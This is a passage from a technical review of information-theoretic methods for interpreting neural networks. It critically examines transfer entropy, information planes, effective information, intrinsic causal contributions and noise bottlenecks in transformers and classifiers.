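Each input provides one sample, so an analyst needs many inputs but doesn't have to assume that every layer follows the same rule. $Y_{\ell+k-1}$ is difficult to find. An attention head in layer 10 has no earlier state, because the heads in layer 9 are different components with different weights. If $Y$ has no past, the formula reduces to ordinary mutual information.

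The residual stream does have a past, since each layer adds an update $u_\ell$ to it, so that $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell$. Fernando (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that its activations are highly correlated from layer to layer. For someone who already knows $h_{\ell-1}$, learning $h_\ell$ is the same as learning the update, so

$$I(X; h_\ell\mid h_{\ell-1}) = I(X; u_\ell\mid h_{\ell-1}).$$

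Transfer entropy into the stream therefore excludes information that the stream only carries forward. If an early head writes something that stays in the stream unchanged for 20 layers, its presence adds nothing to the transfer entropy at any of those layers, even if the last one depends on it.

The result also depends on how much of the stream the analyst treats as the past. The whole stream, at every position in the text, determines the next layer exactly, so conditioning on all of it makes the transfer entropy from every source zero. If the analyst conditions on only one of the stream's thousands of coordinates, a source can have positive transfer entropy merely because it shares information with the other coordinates. The analyst therefore has to condition on some intermediate part of the stream, and nothing in the network determines which part.

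Mechanistic Validity interprets zero transfer entropy with high mutual information as a sign of a common cause. The twin arrangement is a counterexample, since its two units have a common cause and a transfer entropy of 1 bit. The page gives no results. The script it recommends perturbs one component and measures the change downstream. Because this is an interventional method, its output wouldn't show whether a passive estimate is right.

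#### Token position

A language model writes one token at a time, which gives every component a series of values. But most of the computation happens within the processing of a single token. Heads in layer 3 affect heads in layer 20 at the same token, and transfer entropy misses this because it only relates values at one token to values at the next. The causal model in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) allows for both delayed and instantaneous dependence between learned concepts. Directed information would also cover both, because it includes the source's present value.

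Influence can pass from one token to the next by two routes. Attention lets a head use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens. Any other influence, including a head's influence on its own next value, must go through the token the model has just generated, because only that token is fed back to the first layer. The head therefore does not carry its previous value forward as memory, though that value may still be a good predictor of the next one.

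#### Successive inputs

Developers usually shuffle the training data. If the inputs are independent and the weights are fixed, a neuron's response to one picture gives no information about any neuron's response to the next, so the transfer entropy is exactly zero for every pair of neurons, connected or not. In the three-unit examples, each unit passed on its output one step later, so the delay in the formula matched a delay in the network. A feedforward classifier has no such delay, because it finishes processing one picture before the next arrives.

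An analyst could instead pair the two neurons' responses to the same picture. That can detect dependence, but earlier pictures don't help to predict the target, so the measure is again ordinary mutual information.

#### Training steps

*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) treats each pass through the training data as one time step. Grokking is a late, sudden improvement on data that a model hasn't seen. Tensor networks are models that represent one very large array of numbers as a product of small ones. The paper calculates transfer entropy between pairs of units in different layers and averages it over all pairs.

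Used this way, transfer entropy describes how a model learns, not how the finished model handles an input. Two layers may also change together because both respond to the same errors. The statistics of the series drift during training, but a standard estimate treats them as constant. The title of *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) indicates that drift also undermines the usual check against chance, which compares an estimate with estimates from shuffled data.

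### Estimating transfer entropy from activations

The simplest estimator of transfer entropy sorts activations into bins and counts how often each combination of bins occurs. Transfer entropy with one step of history involves three variables, so there are 8 possible combinations if each activation is either high or low, and 1,000 if each has ten bins. Every further variable multiplies that number again. Andonie, Caţaron and Moldovan (2025), in *Transfer Entropy in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that the method doesn't scale beyond three single-number variables and is sensitive to bin size.

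Counting also has an upward bias, because chance imbalances in a small sample look like dependence. For two unrelated series of high and low values, the average estimate is about $1/N$ nats by a standard approximation, where $N$ is the number of samples (1 nat is 1.44 bits). That is 0.01 nats for 100 samples and 0.0001 for 10,000. The approximation is less accurate when one of the two values is rare.

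Kernel methods replace fixed bins with a window around each data point. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), a paper with the same title as Fernando's, uses smooth kernels to estimate the mutual information between a residual-stream unit's values in consecutive layers. Andonie and colleagues used a box-shaped kernel for transfer entropy and report that its results were consistent with binning but took more computation.

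Nearest-neighbour methods let the data set the window's size. For each sample, one finds the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour when all three variables are considered together, and then counts how many samples lie within that distance when some of the variables are ignored. The usual formula for transfer entropy is

$$\hat T = \psi(k) + \big\langle \psi(n_{p}+1) - \psi(n_{p,y}+1) - \psi(n_{p,x}+1)\big\rangle,$$

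where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm, and the angle brackets denote an average over samples. The counts $n$ use the target's past alone ($p$), its past and next value ($p,y$), and its past and the source ($p,x$). The grokking study uses an estimator of this family. In high dimensions, though, all samples are about equally far apart, so a "neighbour" is no longer nearby and the counts lose their meaning.

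A neural estimator trains a second network, $f$, to give high scores to real pairs of values and low scores to pairs matched at random. By a result known as the Donsker–Varadhan representation,

$$I(X;Y) \geq \mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}[e^{f}],$$

and better scoring brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. Luxembourg, in *TREET TRansfer Entropy Estimation via Transformers*, applies this to transfer entropy with an attention-based network, assuming that the series are stationary. The analyst still has to decide how to present the data. *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026), which concerns brain imaging, found large differences in performance between estimators that had the same architecture and training and differed only in how the signals were encoded.

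Sample size also limits what any estimator can guarantee. David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that if a lower bound on mutual information must hold with high confidence for every distribution, the value it certifies from $N$ samples can grow no faster than the logarithm of $N$. Doubling the certified number of bits therefore requires squaring the number of samples. The birthday problem explains this limit. If 1,000 draws contain no repeats, the source might have endless possible values or only about a million, since 1,000 draws from a million values often contain no repeat. A million equally likely values amount to 20 bits of entropy, so 1,000 draws can't guarantee much more than that.

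This matters for claims about whole layers, which may carry far more information than anyone could certify from any dataset, but not for two binarised neurons, which can share at most 1 bit, or for information about a yes-or-no label. Transfer entropy is also a difference between two mutual informations, so, as in the pruning experiments, lower bounds on each don't give a lower bound on the difference.

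Some researchers use a language model to estimate transfer entropy between pieces of text. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026), a model scores a person's next post twice, once with another person's earlier posts visible and once with those posts masked from its attention. The difference in log-likelihood estimates the transfer entropy from one person to the other. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) argues that training to predict the next token already equips a transformer for this kind of estimation. These estimates describe the text, so they don't show which parts of the model passed information to which.

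### The dispute over information planes

The longest argument about information measures in trained networks concerns mutual information, and the central issue was how to estimate it. *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie, 2024) reviews the history. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby plotted how much information each layer $T$ has about the input, $I(X;T)$, against how much it has about the correct output, $I(Y;T)$, as training went on. Such a plot is called an information plane. They described a short fitting phase followed by a long compression phase, in which layers lose information about the input. They proposed that compression explains why networks do well on new data.

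Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that the result doesn't hold for all networks. They found compression in networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, but much less with ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit. Some networks did well on new data without compressing, while others did poorly despite compressing. Saxe and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the assumptions researchers make to get a finite number out of a deterministic network.

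A single unit can reproduce both phases. Suppose its input $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its weight is $w$, and the analyst sorts its output into bins of width 0.5. The table shows the estimated information about the input, in bits, as training increases $w$.

| Weight $w$ | $\tanh(wx)$ | ReLU, $\max(0, wx)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 3.02 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 4.80 |

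The tanh unit's estimate rises, then falls as larger weights push nearly all outputs into the two outermost bins. This looks like fitting followed by compression, but the unit loses no information, because $x$ can be recovered from the exact value of $\tanh(wx)$ at every weight in the table. The ReLU unit's estimate keeps rising because its outputs spread over more bins, although its exact output gives the same information about $x$ at every weight.

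Adding noise instead of binning has a similar effect, since noise blurs nearby outputs together. Both methods detect something real about the layer, but not a loss of information. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues, who proved that the true value stays constant, traced the apparent compression to inputs of the same class clustering together. This clustering is useful to know about, and researchers can measure it directly.

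#### Replacing mutual information with transfer entropy

Because of the conflict, Moldovan and colleagues tried transfer entropy, which is directional and accounts for time. They classified each neuron's activation as high or low, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, and calculated transfer entropy between neurons in adjacent layers during training. They used the sequence of training samples as the time axis.

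In networks with one hidden layer, transfer entropy fell during each epoch (one pass through the training data) and from one epoch to the next. In convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, it fell along with the training error. One interpretation of the decline is that the networks were compressing irrelevant information.

Estimation bias could be a simpler explanation for the decline within an epoch. In the small networks, transfer entropy was recalculated after each training sample, up to the length of the epoch. If the series grows as samples arrive, the upward bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so the estimate falls even when the true value is zero throughout. This shrinking bias doesn't explain the decline between epochs, which compares series of the same length. That decline could occur because the weights change less as training settles, so the two neurons share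 less drift.

One of their tests fits poorly with compression. They trained a network with three hidden layers to classify iris flowers, using windows of 20 samples, and it reached 97% accuracy within 10 epochs. When they continued training to 200 epochs, the average transfer entropies hardly changed, although a long compression phase should have shown up in that period.

The later review by Andonie and colleagues is inconsistent about how transfer entropy varies across layers. In one passage, transfer entropy is higher in the initial layers and decreases with depth. In another, it is highest in the final layers, as the original experiments found. Nobody altered a neuron or a connection to test whether high transfer entropy predicted an effect, so the curves are best read as a way to monitor training.

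### Transfer entropy as a training aid

Most of this group's work uses transfer entropy to speed up learning. In *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021, first published 2020) started with small networks with one hidden layer. They recorded whether each neuron's output exceeded a threshold and calculated the transfer entropy $te$ for every connection from three values: the target neuron's outputs on the current and next training samples, and the source neuron's output on the current one. They then trained the network again, multiplying each weight update by $1-te$. According to the 2025 review, such networks needed 7 to 10 times fewer epochs on some datasets.

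Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie extended the method to five image datasets in *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (2024, first published in 2021). A convolutional network has too many pairs of neurons to measure them all, so the researchers measured only the last two layers, over a sliding window of 90 to 4,000 samples. The table compares training with and without transfer entropy (TE).

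| Dataset | Epochs to reach the target accuracy, with TE / without | Total training time in seconds, with TE / without |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 6 | 10,550 / 492 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23 / 28 | 1,720 / 1,162 |
| STL-10 | 5 / 7 | 128 / 53 |
| SVHN | 9 / 11 | 4,587 / 5,369 |
| USPS | 3 / 3 | 1,138 / 102 |

The method needed fewer epochs on four of the five datasets but took less time on only one. On CIFAR-10 it took 21 times as long. Training diverged when Moldovan and colleagues applied the method to the convolutional layers. Measuring every pair of kernels (the small filters in those layers) also added three days per epoch, even for USPS, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. Applying the correction to an already trained network gave inconsistent results from run to run.

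Faster learning wouldn't show that transfer entropy had found the connections that matter. In the convolutional version, the correction multiplies the updated weights themselves, not only their latest change. Developers often shrink weights slightly at each step to stabilise training, and the correction could work in a similar way even if the transfer entropies didn't identify important connections. Using a random 10% of the neurons was enough to improve accuracy significantly. A direct test would be to shuffle the transfer entropies among the connections and train again. If learning were just as fast, the information about individual connections would be irrelevant to the speedup.

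The size of the values is another reason for doubt. Andonie and colleagues report that long series tend to give transfer entropies between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$, which they found too small to be useful. Chance alone would produce values of about that size in series of ten thousand to a million samples, even if the true value were zero, as it must be for a fixed network with independent inputs. Shorter windows made the values large enough to affect training, but they also increase the chance component.

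The group has also changed its interpretation of high transfer entropy. In the paper on convolutional networks, it means that information passes efficiently between two neurons, so the algorithm should leave their connection alone. In the 2025 review, it reflects a discrepancy between the neurons' activations and calls for a "prominent update". But the factor $1-te$ makes the update smaller when $te$ is larger, which fits only the earlier interpretation.

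Andonie and colleagues also describe a version for graph networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They calculate transfer entropy between the feature vectors of two nodes, using a feature's position in the vector in place of time. The order of features is often arbitrary, and in that case reordering them would change the transfer entropy without changing the nodes. Average accuracy rose from 84.32% to 87.95% on the citation dataset Cora. On the other eight datasets it changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, falling slightly on three.

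According to the review, high transfer entropy values indicate strong causal relationships but give no direct insight into what a network has learned. A decision also involves billions of paths, which, according to the review, nobody can reconstruct just by observing the network. The review's conclusion still presents transfer entropy as a route to more explainable AI, but none of the experiments it describes deletes or patches a connection to test that claim.

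### Maps meant as explanations

Davis, Marculescu and colleagues present Neural Information Flow, a measure for explaining neural networks, in *On Network Science And Mutual Information For Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. It combines approximate mutual information between neurons with methods from network science, the study of large graphs. The measure quantifies the flow between any two neurons and scores how much each input feature contributes.

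Mutual information needs no time axis, which avoids the problem of shuffled inputs. The wiring can give the direction, since information in a feedforward network only moves towards the output. But the measure would still assign a flow to the twins and miss an XOR, unless the rest of the method corrects for these errors. The paper's abstract describes no test in which the researchers alter the network.

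The most direct proposal for transformers is Barham's (2025) doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy*. Barham proposes to map flows between a transformer's components with a method borrowed from neuroscience, and to answer criticisms of transfer entropy. The aim is to explain transformers rather than train them faster. The abstract contains no measurements and doesn't specify the time axis or a test by intervention, so it isn't evidence that such maps work.

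### Attention heads followed from token to token

Two studies from 2026 use token position as time and check their results by damaging the model. Neither measures transfer entropy itself. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, gave models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. Each model wrote 100 tokens per prompt. At each token they recorded the length of the vector that each attention head put out. (For the DeepSeek model they used "experts", blocks of the network that switch on for some tokens and not others.)

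For every pair of heads, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then decomposed the information that the pair's present values give about its next values. At each of these two steps, the pair can hold information redundantly, synergistically, only in the first head, or only in the second, which makes 16 combinations. They used two of these, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy, and ranked heads by the balance between them.

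If two heads always hold the same bit, and it never changes within a response, their persistent redundancy is 1 bit. If instead each head looks random on its own, but whether the two agree stays fixed, their persistent synergy is 1 bit. In both cases the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Transfer entropy from one head to the other is made up of four of the other 14 combinations, so persistent redundancy and persistent synergy never contribute to it. Exchanging the two heads also leaves both quantities unchanged, so scores based on them can't be used to determine which head informs the other.

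In the ranking, synergy consistently dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. Pythia-1B has published snapshots from different stages of training, and in these the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the ranking in three ways. Deactivating heads in order of synergy changed the model's predictions more than deactivating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on a mathematics test more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads reduced accuracy least. They also trained only half of the heads in a small mathematics model with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Over five runs, training the synergistic half outperformed training a random half by about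 1.4 standard deviations and training the redundant half by about 5. With ordinary training on worked examples, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same two scores on five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Their series came from only ten school-level mathematics questions, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. They again found the synergistic heads concentrated in the middle layers, and removing these heads from a Gemma model reduced its accuracy the most. But when they measured whole layers using the MLPs alone, the balance shifted gradually towards synergy with depth. Including attention produced a more distinct peak in the intermediate-to-late middle layers.

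Zhang and colleagues also measured dependence between layers by intervention. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer, recomputed only that later layer, and recorded how much its output changed. Later layers' outputs changed most when the middle layers' contributions were removed. This method gives a directed map from layer to layer, which the information scores can't provide.

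These experiments are stronger evidence than the results on training speed because they link a score computed from observation alone to the effects of damaging large models. However, the score may identify important layers rather than important heads. Synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so removing them concentrates the damage there, while removing random heads spreads it across the model. A stricter comparison would remove the same number of random heads from the same layers.

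Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that reducing a head to the length of its output vector is another weakness. Two outputs of the same length can point in opposite directions and have opposite effects on the rest of the network. If many heads respond more strongly to certain tokens, such as names or numbers, the lengths of their outputs will rise and fall together even if no head influences another.

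Attention heads share a great deal of information. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a weighted sum of the activations of a few other heads, from the same layer or earlier ones, closely approximates a given head's activations. The study used about 30,000 tokens for each of three models. Heads in the same layer can't affect each other while the model processes a token, so any prediction between them reflects their common input.

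Conditioning on other heads could remove some of the false links that this creates between pairs, but the computation required grows quickly. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues worked with pairs because a full decomposition over all heads is intractable. Zhang and colleagues also list the restriction to pairs as a limitation, since it can miss interactions within larger groups. They add that their interventions show which components matter but do not fully specify the algorithm those components carry out.

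## Measures computed by setting activations or adding noise

The researchers who followed attention heads from token to token computed their scores from recordings, then damaged the models as a check. An analyst can also make the intervention part of the measure. *An information integration theory of consciousness* describes such a measure for two brain regions, A and B. The analyst replaces A's outputs with independent noise sources and measures how much information B's responses carry about the noise. B can't affect the noise, so all of this information must come from A's effect on B.

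In a trained network, an analyst can overwrite a whole layer with exact values, leave the weights unchanged, and repeat the run ten million times. Nobody has this kind of control over every neuron in a brain region. The analyst must still choose which values to set and how often to set each one, and the measured influence can depend heavily on that choice.

Suppose units A and B each output 0 or 1, and unit Y outputs 1 only when both A and B do. On real inputs, A and B are never both 1, and the other three combinations are equally common.

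| How the analyst sets A and B | How often Y is 1 | Information from A and B to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with 0 and 1 equally likely | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Independently, each with its usual frequency of 1s | 1/9 | 0.50 bits |
| Together, using pairs recorded on real inputs | never | 0 |

The 0.81 and 0.50 bits describe what the wiring could do, whereas the zero describes what it does on real inputs. If an analyst sets a whole layer only to states it has already been in, the next layer responds exactly as before, and the result is the passive mutual information between the two layers. Setting a whole layer therefore adds something only when it creates combinations missing from the recordings, and those combinations may never occur in use. Arrow strength limits this problem by changing the input to one connection at a time and using values that the source normally takes.

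### Driving a layer with noise

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, chose the most random values possible. They set every unit in a layer $L_1$ to independent, uniformly distributed noise, written $H^{\max}$ for maximum entropy, and measure how much of it reaches the next layer, $L_2$:

$$EI = I(L_1;L_2)\mid do(L_1 = H^{\max}).$$

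This quantity is the effective information of the connections between the layers. Marrow and colleagues prefer noise to real inputs because ordinary mutual information changes with the dataset. They want to explain why networks do well on unfamiliar data. They think this must depend on something that stays the same across datasets, namely how the units affect one another.

For a single connection, effective information rises and then falls as the weight grows. It peaks at a weight of about 2.72 for sigmoid units (whose outputs level off at 0 and 1), 1.31 for tanh units and 1 for ReLU units. Marrow and colleagues conclude that the largest weights may not be the most effective, because a very large weight pushes the receiving unit to its limit, where further changes in the source no longer affect its output.

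A ReLU unit has no upper limit, though, so the fall has to come from the range the analyst uses for binning. Suppose the noise runs from 0 to 1, and the analyst sorts input and output into eight bins over that range and puts anything above 1 in the top bin. The connection then carries 2 bits at a weight of 0.5, 3 bits at a weight of 1 and 1.7 bits at a weight of 2. If the output bins covered 0 to 2 instead, the connection would carry 3 bits at a weight of 2 and only 2 bits at a weight of 1.

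#### The causal plane

In a whole layer, information can also disappear because several connections lead to the same unit. Marrow and colleagues separate this loss from the strength of the individual connections:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \sum_{i\in L_1,\ j\in L_2} I(i;j)\mid do(i=H^{\max}),\qquad \text{degeneracy} = \text{sensitivity} - EI.$$

Each term in the sensitivity treats one connection as if the others didn't exist. In a unit that adds two bits, for example, either bit alone would determine the output, so each contributes 1 bit and the sensitivity is 2 bits. When both bits vary, the output is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so the effective information is 1.5 bits. The half-bit difference is degeneracy, which arises because either input could have produced an output of 1.

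Marrow and colleagues plot each layer's degeneracy against its sensitivity, in what they call the causal plane, and track how the layers move during training. They followed three runs of a small network that classified iris flowers from four measurements, and three of another that recognised the digits 0 to 4 in 5 × 5 pixel images. Effective information changed most when the error was falling fastest, and was generally flat once the networks had begun to overfit. Many layers, particularly hidden and output layers, first gained sensitivity and later degeneracy. The digit network's layers moved further apart in the plane than the iris network's, which Marrow and colleagues attribute to the digit task being harder.

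They also compared effective information with the sum of the values for individual pairs of units when the whole layer receives noise. For an XOR gate, the effective information is 1 bit and the pairs add up to 0, so the difference shows a joint effect that a map of pairs would miss. This difference grew larger in the digit networks than in the iris networks. The difference is a single number for the whole layer, so it doesn't identify the units responsible.

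Marrow and colleagues also trained a digit network with five hidden layers. It learned the task as accurately as the original, but all five layers barely moved in the plane, which they take as a sign of redundancy. The design may be redundant, since fewer layers would have been enough, but the trained network isn't, because everything the output layer receives has to pass through all five. Marrow and colleagues didn't delete units or connections to test whether effective information predicts the damage, as the pruning experiments did for M-information flow.

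#### The cost and the realism of the noise

Marrow and colleagues used ten million noise samples per measurement. In their preprint, that was enough for the estimate to level off in layers up to six units wide, with eight bins per unit. Six units have 262,144 joint states at that bin count, and each additional unit multiplies the number by eight.

They argue that binning also answers the objection that information in a deterministic network is infinite, since effective information converges when the number of bins is finite. But for a single connection, the value it converges to depends on how many bins there are. With 64 bins instead of eight, ReLU connections with weights of 0.5 and 1 would carry 5 and 6 bits instead of 2 and 3. However, the preprint found that the total over individual pairs in a layer of 30 units was about the same for any sufficiently large number of bins. In such a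 layer, the other 29 inputs to each unit act as noise, which limits how precisely any single input can determine the output.

A more basic objection is that independent noise puts a layer into states that it never reaches in use. Marrow and colleagues regard the noise as an unbiased sample of a layer's possible states, and therefore as a guide to how the network handles data unlike its training data. But no input can produce most of these states. In their iris network, five hidden units receive four measurements, so the activations for any possible flower lie on a four-dimensional surface in a five-dimensional space. A random point in that space almost never lies on the surface. Effective information therefore measures what a set of connections can transmit, which isn't necessarily what they transmit when the network processes data.

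### Changing the data instead of the activations

One way to avoid unreachable states is to intervene on the input image. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, add that the altered image should still resemble those in the dataset. As an example of an unrealistic change, they describe a loan applicant who is told that a negative number of late payments would have led to approval.

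To stay within the data, they train a second network, a generator $g$, to produce realistic images from a few independent random numbers, or factors. The factors in one group, $\alpha$, should influence the classifier's answer $Y$ as much as possible. The factors in the other group, $\beta$, account for everything else that varies between images. Training looks for the generator that maximises

$$I(\alpha;Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\,p(X)\big),$$

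where $D$ is larger when the generated images are more like the real ones, $X$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues want $\alpha$ to have a large effect as measured by Ay and Polani's information flow, which requires setting $\alpha$ to different values. Setting $\alpha$ gives the same distribution over $Y$ as observing it, $p(y\mid do(\alpha)) = p(y\mid\alpha)$, because the model draws the factors at random and independently of one another, so $\alpha$ and $Y$ have no common cause. The information flow therefore equals the mutual information $I(\alpha;Y)$, which is finite because the classifier chooses among a few classes.

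O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that the causal interpretation depends on these modelling decisions, and that mutual information in general measures only correlation. The analyst must also choose the number of factors and the value of $\lambda$. They recommend starting with $\beta$ alone and adding factors until the images stop improving. The analyst then moves factors from $\beta$ to $\alpha$ one at a time, raising $\lambda$ to keep the images realistic, until the flow stops increasing.

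When a classifier responds to a single direction in the data, the best $\alpha$ provably lies along that direction. But when a classifier answers yes only if two conditions both hold, the explanation depends on $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ makes two factors point the same way, towards the region where both conditions hold, while a larger $\lambda$ makes them point in different directions.

In the first image experiment, a classifier labeled handwritten digits as 3s or 8s. With one factor in $\alpha$ and seven in $\beta$, changing $\alpha$ opened or closed the loops that distinguish the digits, which changed the classifier's answer. Changing the factors in $\beta$ altered features such as thickness and slant but did not change the answer. Heat maps of important pixels, the usual form of explanation, can't separate these effects because a digit's shape and its slant involve the same pixels.

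The second experiment used pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, with two factors in $\alpha$ and four in $\beta$. The flow from $\alpha$ to the classifier's answer was large and the flow from $\beta$ was small, but that was the goal of training. A more informative test replaced one factor at a time with a random value. Accuracy fell significantly when the replaced factor was in $\alpha$ and hardly at all when it was in $\beta$.

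These explanations describe how a classifier's answer depends on its input, not the steps that compute the answer. The method needs only the classifier's probabilities and their gradients with respect to the input. Two networks that gave the same probabilities for every image would receive the same explanation, even if one had three layers and the other thirty. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that explaining one neural network with another that is also hard to understand could give false assurance.

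### Separating what a variable adds from what it inherits

Intrinsic causal contribution credits a variable only with what it adds, whereas arrow strength deliberately ignores how a source got its information. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) explains this with three trains. A delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is the part that B adds to the delay it inherited from A.

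To define it, they write each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise, $X_j = f_j(\mathrm{pa}_j, N_j)$. Substituting these equations into one another expresses the target $X_n$ in terms of the noises alone. The contribution of $X_j$, when the noises in a set $T$ are already known, is

$$ICC(X_j\to X_n\mid T) = \psi(X_n\mid N_T) - \psi(X_n\mid N_j,N_T),$$

where $\psi$ is a measure of uncertainty such as entropy or variance. The result depends on $T$, so they average over all orders in which one could learn the noises. This gives each variable a Shapley value, and the values add up to the target's total uncertainty.

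For example, suppose $Z$ is a fair bit, $X$ copies $Z$ with an error one time in ten, and $Y$ copies $X$ exactly. $X$ contributes 0.23 bits to $Y$ through its errors, and $Z$ contributes the other 0.77. The arrow from $X$ to $Y$ still has a strength of 1 bit, because $Y$ depends entirely on $X$.

For this measure, Janzing and colleagues let the causes of $X_j$ take their natural values, then use a fresh draw of its noise to set $X_j$ to a value it could have had given those causes. The usual intervention instead forces $X_j$ to a value and cuts it off from its causes. Their intervention leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged, so it avoids the unnatural combinations that independent noise creates. They conclude that several notions of causal influence can reasonably coexist, because the result depends on the type of intervention.

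Inside a trained network, however, the measure is trivial. A hidden unit is an exact function of the layer before it and has no noise of its own, so its intrinsic contribution is always zero and everything is attributed to the inputs. Leaving out the inputs and starting the causal graph at a middle layer could give that layer's units nonzero contributions, since Janzing and colleagues point out that inherited information looks original when the model omits its source. But the definition requires the units' noises to be independent, and they wouldn't be, because the units share the same inputs.

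#### Application to a network's inputs

In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Saha, Rathore and colleagues therefore apply the measure only to inputs. They treat the network as a causal model, as does *Neural Network Attributions* (2019), which proposed a way to calculate each input's causal effect on the output. Saha, Rathore and colleagues remove the hidden layers from the graph and connect each input feature directly to the prediction.

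The motivating example is a network that predicts how long patients take to recover. If doctors give severely ill patients more aggressive treatment, the network may associate aggressive treatment with slow recovery. An intrinsic contribution separates the variation that treatment adds from the variation it inherits from the patient's initial condition.

To measure uncertainty about the prediction $\hat Y$, Saha and colleagues use variance, which they describe as often more intuitive than entropy and easier to estimate from limited data. Variance also suits continuous predictions, whereas Janzing and colleagues use entropy only for discrete targets. With $U$ for the noises and $I$ for the set already known, the contribution is

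$$ICC(X_j\to\hat Y\mid I) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[\hat Y\mid U_{I\cup\{j\}}]\big)-\mathrm{Var}\big(E[\hat Y\mid U_I]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)}.$$

One version of their measure averages over all orders of the features, and another over only those orders in which causes come before their effects. Estimating the causal-order version requires only ordinary data and the causal graph. Estimating the all-orders version also requires a generative model that turns independent noises into realistic features. Both versions assume that the analyst knows how the features cause one another, that the graph has no loops and that no hidden variable affects several features. When the features are independent, the causal graph makes no difference, and the measure reduces to Shapley values built from Sobol' indices, an established way of dividing the variance of an output among its inputs.

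Saha and colleagues tested intrinsic contribution on three small ReLU networks, trained on synthetic data, data about cars' fuel consumption and COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. Nobody knows the correct contributions, so they kept the features that each method ranked highest, set the rest to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. A lower score means a smaller change, which suggests a better ranking. On the car data, intrinsic contribution scored 2.52, against 2.72 for the best of seven other methods. On COMPAS, its two versions scored 5.17 and 5.18, against 5.48 for the best alternative. On the synthetic data, intrinsic contribution tied with six of the seven. The score depends only on which features a method ranks highest, so the tied methods probably chose the same ones.

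These results give limited support to the causal part of the method. The test sets features to zero, which ignores the relationships between them, and it measures how much the network relies on a feature, not where that feature's variation came from. The synthetic data also contained a variable $W$ that affects the outcome only through two others. Saha and colleagues count it as a success that $W$ received almost no credit, but by definition $W$'s contribution includes whatever variation the other two inherit from it, so it need not be small just because $W$ acts only through them.

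On COMPAS, the version restricted to causal orders ranked recidivism as the most important feature, the other version ranked it second, and most of the alternative methods gave it little weight. As a check, Saha and colleagues trained classifiers on one feature at a time. The classifiers' scores on a standard measure of accuracy ranged only from 0.891 to 0.897, too close to show which ranking was right.

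### Making noise part of the network

In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) trains image-classifying transformers with noise built in, whereas all the methods so far choose an intervention for a network that is already trained. These transformers divide a picture into patches, each with its own residual stream. Only attention moves information from one patch to another, so measuring everything attention writes to the streams covers all communication between patches.

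Murphy inserts a bottleneck after each of the model's 36 attention heads. A small encoder turns the head's output into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of a few numbers. The model draws those numbers at random from the corresponding Gaussian distributions, and a decoder converts them into the update that goes into the stream. Each number in the message has a cost in nats,

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right),$$

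which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard Gaussian. A message with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 costs nothing, because it is the same noise whatever the picture contains. Moving the mean to 1 costs half a nat, and an exact value, with $\sigma = 0$, would cost infinitely much. The average cost is an upper bound on the information that the message carries about the head's output.

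Training minimises the classification error plus $\beta$ times the total information sent, so $\beta$ now sets the penalty per unit of information. In Murphy's models, training rather than the analyst sets the noise level for each message, and the network must classify pictures with that noise present. The penalty also discourages heads from sending information that later layers don't use, which is a common reason that passive measures overstate a component's importance. The measured number of bits still depends on $\beta$ and on the choice of Gaussian noise.

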